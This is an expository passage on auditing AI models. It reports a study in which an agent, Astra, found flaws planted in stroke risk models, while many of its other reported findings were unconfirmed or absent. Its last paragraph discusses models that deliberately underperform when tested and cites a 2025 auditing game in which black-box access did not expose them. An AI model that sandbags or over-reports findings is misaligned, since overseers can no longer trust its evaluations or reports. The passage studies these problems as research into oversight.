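Users do not always need the lower levels of description. Creel argues that a person can know a system's algorithm, its code or a particular run without knowing the other two, and that in many systems people can know only one of them. Whether that is enough depends on what they want to know.

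Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a hospital's model underestimates the risk for some group of patients. This question is about inputs and predictions, and Liu and Yang's study of real stroke patients suggests that predictions can be enough to answer it. They trained eight models on data from a large trial, made three copies of each, and put one flaw in each copy. One copy might predict too low a risk for a certain group, and another might treat a known risk factor as protective. Astra, which could query the models but not see inside them, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

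For two of the networks, Liu and Yang also supplied the weights, which made little difference. They measured how well Astra's written formula reproduced each network's predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

The regulator should not accept such an audit without checking it. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written to find them found all 24 flaws. Astra also reported many other problems. Of those that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small, and 15% did not seem to be in the model at all. Its formulas had a median of 128 terms, so a doctor could not read one at a glance. Each term's meaning was still clear, because the prompt explained all 25 inputs.

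Predictions are less useful if a user suspects that a model behaves differently when tested. A model that deliberately does badly on a test may give the same answers as one that lacks the ability, and questioning may not reveal the difference. In another auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming. An investigator therefore has a reason to ask for the weights, although someone must still interpret the relevant activations.
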